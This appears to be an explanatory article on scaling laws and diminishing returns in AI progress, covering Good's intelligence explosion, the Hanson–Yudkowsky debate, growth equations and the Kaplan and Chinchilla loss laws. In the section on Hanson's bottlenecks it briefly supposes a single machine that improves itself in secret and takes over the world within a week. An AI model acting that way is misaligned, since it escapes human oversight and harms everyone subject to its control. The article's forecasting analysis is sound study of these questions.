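# Scaling Laws and Diminishing Returns in AI Progress

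## What diminishing returns means for an AI that improves AI

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway in AI progress in which machines take over the work of designing machines, and each generation produces a better one sooner than people could have. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

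Good's argument leaves out the difficulty of each step. The usual objection is that people find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more research than the last. If a machine is ten times better than people at AI research but the next improvement is ten times harder to find, progress is no faster than before. If the improvement is a hundred times harder, progress slows to a tenth of its old pace. The language-model scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 quantify part of this effect with fitted curves that relate a model's error to the computing power used to train it. The curves support the sceptics, since each further cut in error takes more computing power than the one before. How much that matters for self-improvement depends on what counts as output and on how many steps lie between computing power and a better AI researcher.

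Good's loop is often called "recursive self-improvement", but writers mean different things by the phrase. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves it for a system able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". According to a note from METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, some writers apply the phrase to any feedback from models to better models, while others keep it for growth faster than exponential. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), by two METR researchers and seven other economists, avoids it as a technical term and instead examines whether AI progress would keep accelerating if inputs from outside the loop, such as human labour and training compute, stopped growing.

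Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, and its loss is its average error in predicting the next piece, so lower is better. Developers measure the computing power used in training ("compute") in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given result, so if a new method reaches the same loss with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency grew by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, measured by the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year.

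### Input, output and the choice of measure

Returns diminish when each additional unit of input adds less output than the one before. The input may be compute, researchers' hours, or money, and the output is the result on a stated measure.

Many relations in this subject are power laws, y = k·x^a, where x is the input, y the output and k a constant. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^a whatever the starting value of x, which is why a power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, so returns diminish. With an exponent above 1, returns increase. For an output that should fall, such as an error, the exponent is negative, and if it is close to zero, reducing the output takes a large increase in input. With an exponent of −0.1, for example, halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the input. That relation is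 still a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a reader could mistake it for steady progress.

Whether returns diminish can depend on how output is measured. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends equal units of effort on a system that carries out routine tasks, and each unit after the first halves the share of tasks the system gets wrong.

| Units of effort | Tasks done correctly | Tasks per failure | Times that tasks per failure have doubled |
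|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 95% | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 40 | 2 |
| 4 | 98.75% | 80 | 3 |
| Gain from each extra unit | 5, 2.5, 1.25 points: diminishing | 10, 20, 40: increasing | 1, 1, 1: constant |

All the columns describe the same machine, but someone who checks every result by hand will care about the share of correct results, while someone who wants to leave the machine running overnight will care about tasks per failure. The scale of the input also matters. If the rows stood for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of effort, every column would show diminishing returns per unit.

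The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives chess as a real example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Elo ratings, the standard scores for chess players, are logarithms of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, which some papers report as merely linear improvement, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

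### The growth equation

In Good's loop the output comes back as input. The simplest equation for such a loop is

dy/dt = m·y^a

where y is the AI's level of capability, dy/dt is the speed at which that level rises, and m is a constant that stands for everything outside the loop. The exponent a is the strength of the feedback. If a is 1, an AI twice as capable improves twice as fast; if a is 0.5, it improves only 1.41 times as fast. Economists use equations of this family for growth driven by new ideas, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI, argued from them too.

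The exponent a determines how long each doubling of y takes relative to the one before. Each doubling requires twice as large an increase in y, and the AI makes that increase at 2^a times the speed, so it takes 2^(1−a) times as long.

- When a is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last.
- When a is 1, each doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- When a is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last.

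If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take about 75 years at 0.5, ten years at 1, and 3.3 years at 1.5. In the last case, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 years, and the curve approaches a vertical line, a "singularity" in the mathematical sense. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects a real system to do this. He thinks something the equation leaves out must take over before then.

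So the claim that ideas get harder to find is not enough to support the objection. Ord shows this with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which the speed of progress is proportional to L^λ·A^(1−β), where A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, above 0, accounts for later ideas being harder to find. If L stays constant, growth slows as the sceptics predict, because the exponent on A is always below 1.

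But an AI that can do research changes L. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. The amount of AI labour is then the stock of chips times A, and substituting this for L makes the exponent on A equal to 1 + λ − β. The outcome depends on whether λ or β is larger. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and progress accelerates. If β is 1.1, the exponent is 0.7 and progress slows. Each idea is harder to find than the last in both cases, but these diminishing returns stop an explosion only if they push the exponent below 1. Ord notes that this is strictly a model of an explosion in labour, since it multiplies workers of a given ability. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also spend effort on becoming more intelligent.

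The ratio 2^(1−a) does not depend on m, so more money or chips from outside the loop make every doubling faster but leave the pattern from one doubling to the next unchanged. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same threshold by another route. He divides the gain in research productivity that an improvement feeds back by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, small improvements amplify over successive development cycles, and if it is below 1, they die away. He concludes that progress can be fast in a loop that damps every gain, and that a loop just past the threshold can amplify gains too slowly for anyone to notice, so the slope of a benchmark chart cannot show which kind of loop it is.

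The value of a in the equation can change. In Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as a research approach nears its limits, which can end a period of amplification. The equation also treats improvement as continuous, while real AI systems come in generations that take months to design and train. Ord shows that if each cycle of improvement must take at least some minimum time, no singularity is possible, however large the gain from each cycle. Growth can still be faster than any exponential, so much of the worry remains.

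The value of a also depends on how we measure progress. If y grows with a equal to 1, its logarithm grows in a straight line, with an a of 0. If the logarithm grows with an a of 0.5, the feedback loop seems to be weakening, yet y itself is growing faster than any exponential. Ord finds that taking the logarithm does not change whether growth would reach infinity in finite time. For slower growth, "a is below 1" means little without a specified measure. One attraction of using algorithmic efficiency for y, as much recent work does, is that a doubling of efficiency has a definite meaning in FLOP.

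### Four links between computing power and better AI

The exponent a combines four relations, some of which researchers understand much better than others: how compute affects loss, how loss affects ability on tasks, how ability affects research output, and how research output leads to better AI. Better AI software then feeds back into the first relation, because a more efficient algorithm improves a model in much the same way as more compute would.

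Cunningham and colleagues describe such links by their elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent, and for a power law it equals the exponent. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Adding the direct effect of existing techniques on the search for new ones (the 1−β in Jones's model) gives the total, a. Because the elasticities multiply, a large one can offset a small one, as when 0.1 times 20 gives 2. A scaling law with a tiny exponent is therefore compatible with an explosion if small cuts in loss bring large gains further along the loop.

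Scaling laws directly measure only the link from compute to loss. Researchers train models of different sizes, record the loss of each and fit a curve. They can repeat this at small scale with little compute, and both compute and loss are clearly defined.

The link between loss and ability on tasks is less certain. Loss is an average over all the text in a test set, most of it irrelevant to any particular skill, so we can't tell from a slightly lower average which new problems a model can solve. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing compute directly with benchmark scores, using estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. By those estimates, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, so each point takes more FLOP than the last. If capability is instead measured as the exponential of the index,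 as the economists do, its elasticity with respect to compute is about 6.5, so the same data imply steeply increasing returns.

This ambiguity does not affect the estimate for the loop as a whole. If a measure makes ability respond more strongly to compute, it makes research output respond less strongly to ability by the same factor, so the product of the two is unchanged. A weakness of the estimate is its assumption that better algorithms act exactly like extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and 1.5 times for small ones. If so, the effect of compute is an unreliable guide to the effect of algorithms.

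Cunningham and colleagues call the link from a model's ability to research output the hardest to measure. Research also needs people, chips for experiments and chips to run the AI researchers. If these inputs cannot replace one another, a more capable model that proposes a hundred times as many ideas will still be limited by the chips available to test them. One way to estimate the link is to multiply the value of a more capable AI worker, relative to more copies of the old one, by the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers. AI companies publish almost nothing about that share. In its note, METR likewise calls the effect of model capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in its model.

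The sceptics' objection applies most directly to the step from research output to better AI. Economists have found that maintaining a steady rate of improvement in industries from agriculture to semiconductors took ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in studies of AI software, the estimated direct effect of existing techniques is also too small to sustain acceleration by itself. But those estimates leave out what the AI would contribute as a researcher.

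The loop can also start and then stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". In a growth spurt, *a* can stay above 1 while the improvable process still has room for efficiency gains, but it falls as the other process comes to use most of the compute. It recovers only if AI learns to improve that process too.

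## The diminishing-returns objection from 1998 to 2014

### Hanson's bottlenecks

In the 1990s, people who wrote about a coming "singularity" often expected the economy to start growing as fast as computing power, which had doubled about every two years for half a century, while consumption per person took about 35 years to double. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out what a technology would have to do to close that gap.

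His answer depends on the return from the worst investment that anyone still makes. Investors fund the most promising projects first and work down the list until the next project no longer pays. A technology that turns a few good projects into spectacular ones does little for growth, because those projects were going ahead anyway and rivals spend most of the extra profit racing to be first. Growth rises sharply only if the technology raises the return on the worst project still funded, so it has to improve almost every kind of capital.

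The model behind this is small. With the attitude to risk that Hanson takes as standard, the yearly return on the worst project, A, must satisfy

A = (p − n) / (i − s)

where p is the rate at which people discount the future, n is population growth, i is the share of a project's return that goes to its investor, and s is the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital. Consumption per person then grows at s·A − n. Hanson puts p at 3%, n at 1.4% and, somewhat arbitrarily, i at 50%. For 1995 he infers an s of 34%, which gives a return of 10% and growth of 2% a year. If s rose to 45%, the same equations would require a return of 32% and give growth of 13%. At 49%, the figures are 160% and 77%. A fairly small rise in saving separates ordinary growth from explosive growth, but only if inventors keep supplying projects so good that even the worst of them pays 32% or 160% a year.

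Hanson thought diminishing returns made this hard for any single technology. Most production needs land, energy, specialised labour, distribution and regulatory approval, and a dramatic improvement in one of these usually improves the final product only a little. The input that improves most slowly becomes the bottleneck. Even if electricity cost almost nothing to generate, consumers would still pay for transporting it, which makes up most of the price. He listed "diminishing returns to raw computation" among the reasons why fast computers need not make a fast economy. Yet he did not rule out explosive growth. Historical trends in saving suggested that the accumulation of all new technologies would bring the fast mode in about a century and a half, although he described one of his growth figures for 1750 as very crude.

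Hanson returned to the argument ten years later in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular gain in one of them improves the tractor only slightly. If engineers keep improving that part by equal steps, each step helps the whole less than the last. If the part accounts for a tenth of the tractor's price, making it free saves only a tenth. Hanson applied the same reasoning to whole industries, writing that radical nanotechnology would at best cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of US output. He added that innovators use up the easy ideas, but a larger economy can explore more ideas, so growth can speed up or slow down.

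Human labour was the exception, because wages took about two-thirds of all income in rich countries and much of the rest paid for labour indirectly. Hanson therefore expected machines that could do most human mental work to shorten the economy's doubling time from about 15 years to a month or less, even if they were no smarter than people. His diminishing-returns argument is compatible with extremely fast growth, but it counts against an explosion that starts in one part of the economy, such as a single machine that improves itself in secret and takes over the world within a week.

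### Reinvested interest

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to be local, and he debated the point with Hanson in blog posts during 2008. Much of the disagreement was about which feedback loops matter, since computers already helped people design better computers without causing an explosion.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, explained the difference between a one-time gain and strong recursion with a parable about bonds. A man who earns $100,000 a year and normally spends all of it buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. He spends the interest too, so his income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. If he instead starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holdings compound at 4% a year and reach about $711,000 after fifty years. The test of strong recursion is to add outside money and see whether later earnings rise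 in proportion.

Yudkowsky applied the test to Moore's Law, which he took to mean that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months. He guessed that the next doubling might take 19 months if Intel's engineers worked on ten-year-old computers, and 17 months if they had computers from ten years in the future. By this test, the loop was weak. He had no inside knowledge of Intel, and one reader objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998.

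He then imagined the engineers themselves as software running on the chips they design. Suppose each doubling of chip speed takes 18 months of research as the researchers experience it. Once the chips are twice as fast, the next doubling takes nine months of calendar time. The one after that takes four and a half months, and the infinite series of doublings takes 36 months in total. This corresponds to an exponent of 2 in the growth equation. Engineers running at 64 times human speed would also need only eight weeks to get past a stall in chip technology that takes ten years of research to overcome.

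Yudkowsky called this scenario unrealistic and meant it only to show how far a strong loop can bend a curve. Hanson replied that growth factors can encourage one another in a loop without accelerating growth. He also thought the model was too stark because it left out elements common to even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, can be used to speed up its own code, but only once, as with the single bond.

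### The narrow middle

Yudkowsky concluded that a process that uses its own output to improve itself should either run out of improvements quickly or accelerate rapidly. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely. He argued that the steady progress people were used to was no guide to how such a process would behave, because it came from human brains whose basic design had stayed the same while their tools improved.

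In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalled questioning Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the extrapolation of Moore's Law, about a chart in which the trend continued at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. When Yudkowsky asked why minds running on such computers would not speed up the trend, Kurzweil suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. He allowed that the difficulty might jump at some point, but thought it would be a strange coincidence if that happened just as AIs began doing research.

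Phil Goetz, a regular critic in the blog discussions, objected to Yudkowsky's reasoning about the middle case, a takeoff at a speed people could comfortably watch. Yudkowsky had said that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff, because real development would be full of bottlenecks and sudden windfalls. Goetz said that Yudkowsky should then admit ignorance and stop calling the middle case unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that predicting the exact course and judging the middle case unlikely were different problems. Astronomers may not know exactly where an asteroid will go, but they can still know that only a small range of paths would bring it to Earth. Similarly, he argued, the speeds people find comfortable to watch are a small part of all possible speeds. Goetz answered that the AI would not start at a random speed. People would do most of the work of improving it for years, and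 it would then depend on the human economy for parts, so at first it would be tied to human timescales. He limited his objection to the first year or decade.

The range of exponents that gives roughly steady growth depends on how much growth the question covers. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year. The first ten doublings then take about 14 years with an exponent of 0.9 in the growth equation, ten years with ordinary exponential growth, and seven and a half with an exponent of 1.1. In all three cases, capability improves a thousandfold over roughly a decade, without exploding or stalling. But a hundred doublings take 15 years with an exponent of 1.1 and about 14,000 years with 0.9. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore strong for the long run, where growth stays steady only if the exponent is almost exactly 1. Over Goetz's first decade, a fairly wide range of exponents would give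 roughly steady growth. Neither of them had evidence about which exponents were likely.

### Chess ratings

Sceptics had some data from chess. Each doubling of an unchanged program's computing power adds a roughly constant amount to its search depth and to its Elo rating, so a linear gain in rating takes an exponential increase in computing power.

In 2010 one sceptic generalised this into a rule that each doubling of resources increases capability by about the same amount. He found the pattern in the game of Go, computer memory, programming effort, and the brains of animals from worms to vertebrates. On this view, an AI trying to improve itself must double its resources for each noticeable improvement and cannot escape the pattern.

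"The same increase" could mean two things. If capability rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of resources, say from 10 to 20 to 30, returns are logarithmic and a self-improving system improves more and more slowly. If it rises by a fixed proportion, say from 10 to 20 to 40, the relation is a power law and the system may keep growing exponentially. When readers pressed him, the rule's author chose the second meaning. He claimed only that feeding improvements back into the system would never produce growth faster than a steady exponential. That is Yudkowsky's middle case, and it is still very fast if the doubling time is short.

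Chess programs have also improved through better algorithms. By Yudkowsky's figures, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion operations per second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program, reached 3,202 on an ordinary desktop processor with 2.4 billion. That is a lead of about 500 points, or odds of about 18 to 1, with a fifth of the computing power. Other critics of the 2010 rule made the same point about factoring large numbers. Experts had expected one published challenge to stand for an enormously long time even with faster computers, but it was solved within years because mathematicians found better algorithms.

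In 2008 Yudkowsky had already discussed a contrast between chess programs and human players, who seem to gain rating points roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying, over a wide range of ratings. He did not find this strange, because Deep Blue searched the raw tree of possible moves, while Kasparov searched regularities he had learned to see in the game. Raw search gives logarithmic returns, and a mind that compresses the problem gets roughly linear ones. He supposed that an AI might fall between the two, so that a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power made it only ten times as effective. That is a power law with an exponent of 0.25, which means steeply diminishing returns, but he still thought a tenfold speed-up worth having.

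The contrast with human players weakens the inference from chess programs to all thinking. But it rests on a loose observation about those players, and it does not show which kind of learner an AI doing AI research would resemble. The shape of the curves also depends on the scale. Measured in odds of winning instead of Elo points, even the chess program's "diminishing" curve is a power law. A player who gains 100 points from each equal stretch of study multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each time.

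Humans were hard to reconcile with the 2010 rule, because their brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet they run the world. The sceptic argued that chimpanzees were already highly developed in almost everything except the use of symbols, so evolution had one gap to fill. He argued that computers have no such gap, because engineers have worked on every promising ability and copy one another's advances. Yudkowsky responded that this gave no reason to think there was only one jump of that kind. The sceptic has a point about copying, since a breakthrough that spreads cannot put one project far ahead. Neither side could show whether another such gap exists.

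### How hard each improvement may become

The objection can also be stated in terms of what one mind can design. The philosopher David Chalmers called the crucial premise the proportionality thesis. In the 2012 wording that Yudkowsky quotes, it holds that an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that a mind can design.

Suppose people at level 100 can build a machine at level 110. By the thesis, that machine can design a successor 10% better than itself, at 121, which can in turn design one at 133, and the levels keep rising by the same proportion. If instead each percentage gain is half the previous one, the machine at 110 can build only one at 115.5, the next reaches 118.4, and the series levels off at around 121. The outcome depends on whether the percentage gains shrink, and the thesis does not specify how long each generation takes.

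In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake" that would make gains shrink. They argued that the further scientists get in understanding a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. In 2014, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam argued that building a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard.

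Suppose the total research needed to reach capability y is proportional to y^d, where d measures how steeply the difficulty rises, and an AI of capability y does research at a speed proportional to y. Each time capability doubles, the next doubling requires 2^d times as much research, but the AI works twice as fast, so that doubling takes 2^(d−1) times as long as the one before.

| Value of d | Total research needed when capability doubles | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Long-run growth |
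|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 0.71 | Reaches infinity in finite time |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 1 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 1.41 | As the square of time |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2 | In a straight line |

If Naam is right about the difficulty, d is above 1 and there is no explosion from this source, but progress continues. Even if a mind twice as capable takes four times the research, capability rises in a straight line for as long as the law holds, considerably faster than the same researchers would manage without the loop. The choice between fizzling and exploding therefore leaves out many growth curves that are slowing but substantial. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that most of them are very slow or very fast by human standards, depending on where they start.

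For the objection to hold, though, diminishing returns would have to apply to AI research in particular. The difficulty of understanding the brain is a weaker objection to AI that is built without copying the brain, and nobody in 2014 had measured d for designing minds.

### Yudkowsky's request for return curves

By 2013 Yudkowsky thought the debate needed explicit curves. He compared self-improvement to the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A pile's reaction grows if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it produces fewer. In Fermi's pile the average was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The average was the same in both cases, but the speed of growth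 depended on how soon the new neutrons arrived. Similarly, an AI gets returns sooner from rewriting its own code or renting more computers than from waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky laid out three positions on this scale.

- In the "intelligence fizzle", exponentially more computing power buys only linear gains, and self-improvement dies out.
- In the "intelligence combustion", a view he roughly attributed to Hanson, AI progress comes from the whole economy and growth speeds up gradually.
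- In the "intelligence explosion", the AI reinvests its gains in a larger, faster or better-designed mind and leaves human growth curves behind.

Suppose an AI spends 1,024 units of work on improving itself, and its return is the base-2 logarithm of that work. It gains 10 units. If it adds these to the original 1,024 and tries again, its return is 10.014. A third round raises the return by only about two hundred-thousandths, so the loop converges almost at once. But this calculation counts the gain in the same units as the work. If each of the 10 units instead doubled research speed, much as each fixed gain in rating multiplies a chess player's odds of winning, the AI would work 1,024 times as fast and the loop would grow exponentially. To show that self-improvement would fizzle, a sceptic therefore has to establish both that returns are logarithmic and that the scale measures what the AI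 can put back into research.

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence for an intelligence explosion. Human ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains did not seem to require exponentially more selection. He admitted that this was a great oversimplification. He also listed evidence against an explosion. The number of scientific papers doubled about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded from this mixed record that no single law governs returns on thinking, and that choosing a favourite historical example cannot settle the question.

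He wanted each side to write down its assumed curves, define their inputs and outputs, say which curves history had already ruled out, and derive its forecast from those that remained. He expected this to give a few yes-or-no answers at best. He did not build the full model himself, but he concluded that history rules out most regular curves that would prevent an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky's main support for that conclusion was Moore's Law. He argued that any difficulty curve steep enough to stop an explosion would imply that human engineers could not have improved chips exponentially, and they did. The argument's weak point is that engineering effort also grew. His own list includes the point that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each generation of chips. If progress is exponential over time because the effort behind it also grows exponentially, it tells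 us little about what a constant team would achieve.

The ratio of the two growth rates, d in the table above, is the useful number. If chip speed doubles twice each time total research doubles once, d is 0.5, and researchers running on their own chips would speed up. If the two double together, d is 1. Yudkowsky said that computing power had doubled faster than Intel's investment, which puts d below 1 and supports his argument. The comparison is rough because annual investment differs from accumulated research. Machine researchers would also still have to wait for factories, as Hanson's bottlenecks suggest. Economists now estimate the same kind of ratio, called r, for AI software.

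### What would have proved each side wrong

The logarithmic version of the objection would fail if researchers found a kind of AI whose research speed at least doubled with every doubling of total research effort, over many doublings. Rising test scores would not be enough, since they might reflect only the choice of scale. A few lucky improvements would not be enough either, because the sceptics always granted that easy improvements come early.

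Hanson's version of the objection would be wrong if one project improved itself far ahead of its rivals while its suppliers and the rest of the economy continued as before, or if a technology with narrow uses visibly raised world growth. In the figures for 1950 to 2003 that he cited in IEEE Spectrum, no single technology had much visible effect on growth. A general boom after machines replaced most human labour would not be evidence against his version, because he predicted one.

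Yudkowsky's claim would fail if AI systems became good enough to develop AI theory, did most of the research, and progress then continued for many doublings without stalling or accelerating explosively. He placed the takeoff at the point where an AI understands how to do AI research, so neither slow progress before then nor an AI that only helps its engineers work a little faster is evidence against him. Records showing that AI research effort had to more than double for each doubling of research capability would also have counted against his reading of history. In 2014, nobody had such records for AI, and no AI was doing AI research.

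## The language-model scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In 2013 Yudkowsky wanted both sides of the debate to write down their return curves. Researchers later fitted some because training a large language model costs so much that a developer can usually do it only once, and they wanted to predict its performance from small, cheap models. Their curves describe how loss depends on compute, which is one step in getting from computing power to a better AI researcher.

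### Kaplan's law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 5% means a loss of about 3, and 13.5% means a loss of about 2. Developers average the loss over text the model did not see in training.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how a language model's average prediction error depends on compute, the amount of training text, and the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models' depth and width hardly affected this error as long as the number of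 parameters stayed the same.

On logarithmic axes, the loss fell in a nearly straight line as parameters, data or compute increased, provided the other two were plentiful. The exponents were −0.076, −0.095 and −0.050, respectively. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude.

With loss proportional to C^−0.050, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Because the exponent is so close to zero, a small error in it greatly changes this multiple. The team first fitted an exponent of 0.057, which would put a halving at about 190,000 times the compute. They revised the exponent to 0.050 after adjusting for having trained every model with the same batch size, the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates.

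Kaplan and colleagues made the sceptics' point themselves, writing that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". Their trends showed no sign of levelling off, but they knew that this had to happen eventually. Their formula lets loss fall towards zero, which no model can reach because text is partly unpredictable. They estimated that the formula would break down at or before roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, at a loss of about 1.7, and warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. They thought this point was many orders of magnitude away. Two years later, DeepMind trained a model with about two-thirds of that compute.

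### Chinchilla's law

That model was Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, designed it after training more than 400 smaller models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. Together they make up the reducible loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

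Training compute is approximately 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

A developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Adding 1% to N and taking 1% from D leaves compute the same, while the size term falls by α percent and the data term rises by β percent. At the best split these changes cancel, so

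α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and both shrink by the same factor. Halving them takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters and 2^(1/β) times the tokens. With the published constants that is 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the tokens, and compute grows by the product, about 91 times. In general, if the developer always chooses the best split,

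L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent is about −0.15. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%.

For ten times the compute, the 2020 paper recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. This comparison covers only one pair of large runs, and the team had also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

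Much of the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 studies comes from how they counted parameters and the sizes of the models they studied. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) simulated 20 models of the sizes used in the 2020 study, with losses taken from the 2022 formula. When it left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, as the 2020 team had done, it arrived at something close to the 2020 advice. Advice based on small models can therefore be wrong for large ones.

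### Epoch's re-analysis

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) refitted the 2022 formula. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed the results of 240 training runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart. Their constants fit this reconstructed data much better than the original constants did.

They traced the gap to two mistakes. DeepMind's fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed, and the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rounding alone shifts the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published fit implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new fit implies about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used.

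Putting each set of constants into the exponent derived above gives the following results.

| Fit | Floor (E) | α | β | Compute exponent | Compute to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | −0.154 | 91 times |
| The same, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 | −0.155 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.348 | 0.366 | −0.178 | 49 times |
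| The same, with five outlying runs | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | −0.196 | 35 times |

The outliers are runs with very little text for the model's size, which the formula fits badly. The losses were also read from the colours of a chart, so each is precise only to about 0.01. So the best estimate is that halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute, with a plausible range from a few dozen to about 90.

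The form of the equation is not settled either. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both laws to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. The 2022 form explained 78% of the variation on average, and the 2020 form explained 50%. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both forms and predicts larger models with less error than the 2022 form on the same data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), scaling laws are local empirical models, not universal theorems, because their slopes differ between experimental regimes.

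### Why a million became fifty

The 2020 law treats all of the loss as removable, so its million-fold increase in compute halves the whole loss. The fifty-fold increase halves only the part above the floor.

With Epoch's constants, the 2022 formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.974, of which 1.817 is the floor and 0.157 is reducible. The table applies the formula beyond that point, always with the best split between model size and data. The last column converts the average loss to a probability.

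| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Whole loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 49 | 0.078 | 1.896 | 15.0% |
| 2,400 | 0.039 | 1.856 | 15.6% |
| 116,000 | 0.020 | 1.837 | 15.9% |

The reducible loss halves at each step, but the total loss falls by only 7% across the table. If the formula holds, no increase in scale can halve the total loss to 0.99, because it cannot fall below 1.817.

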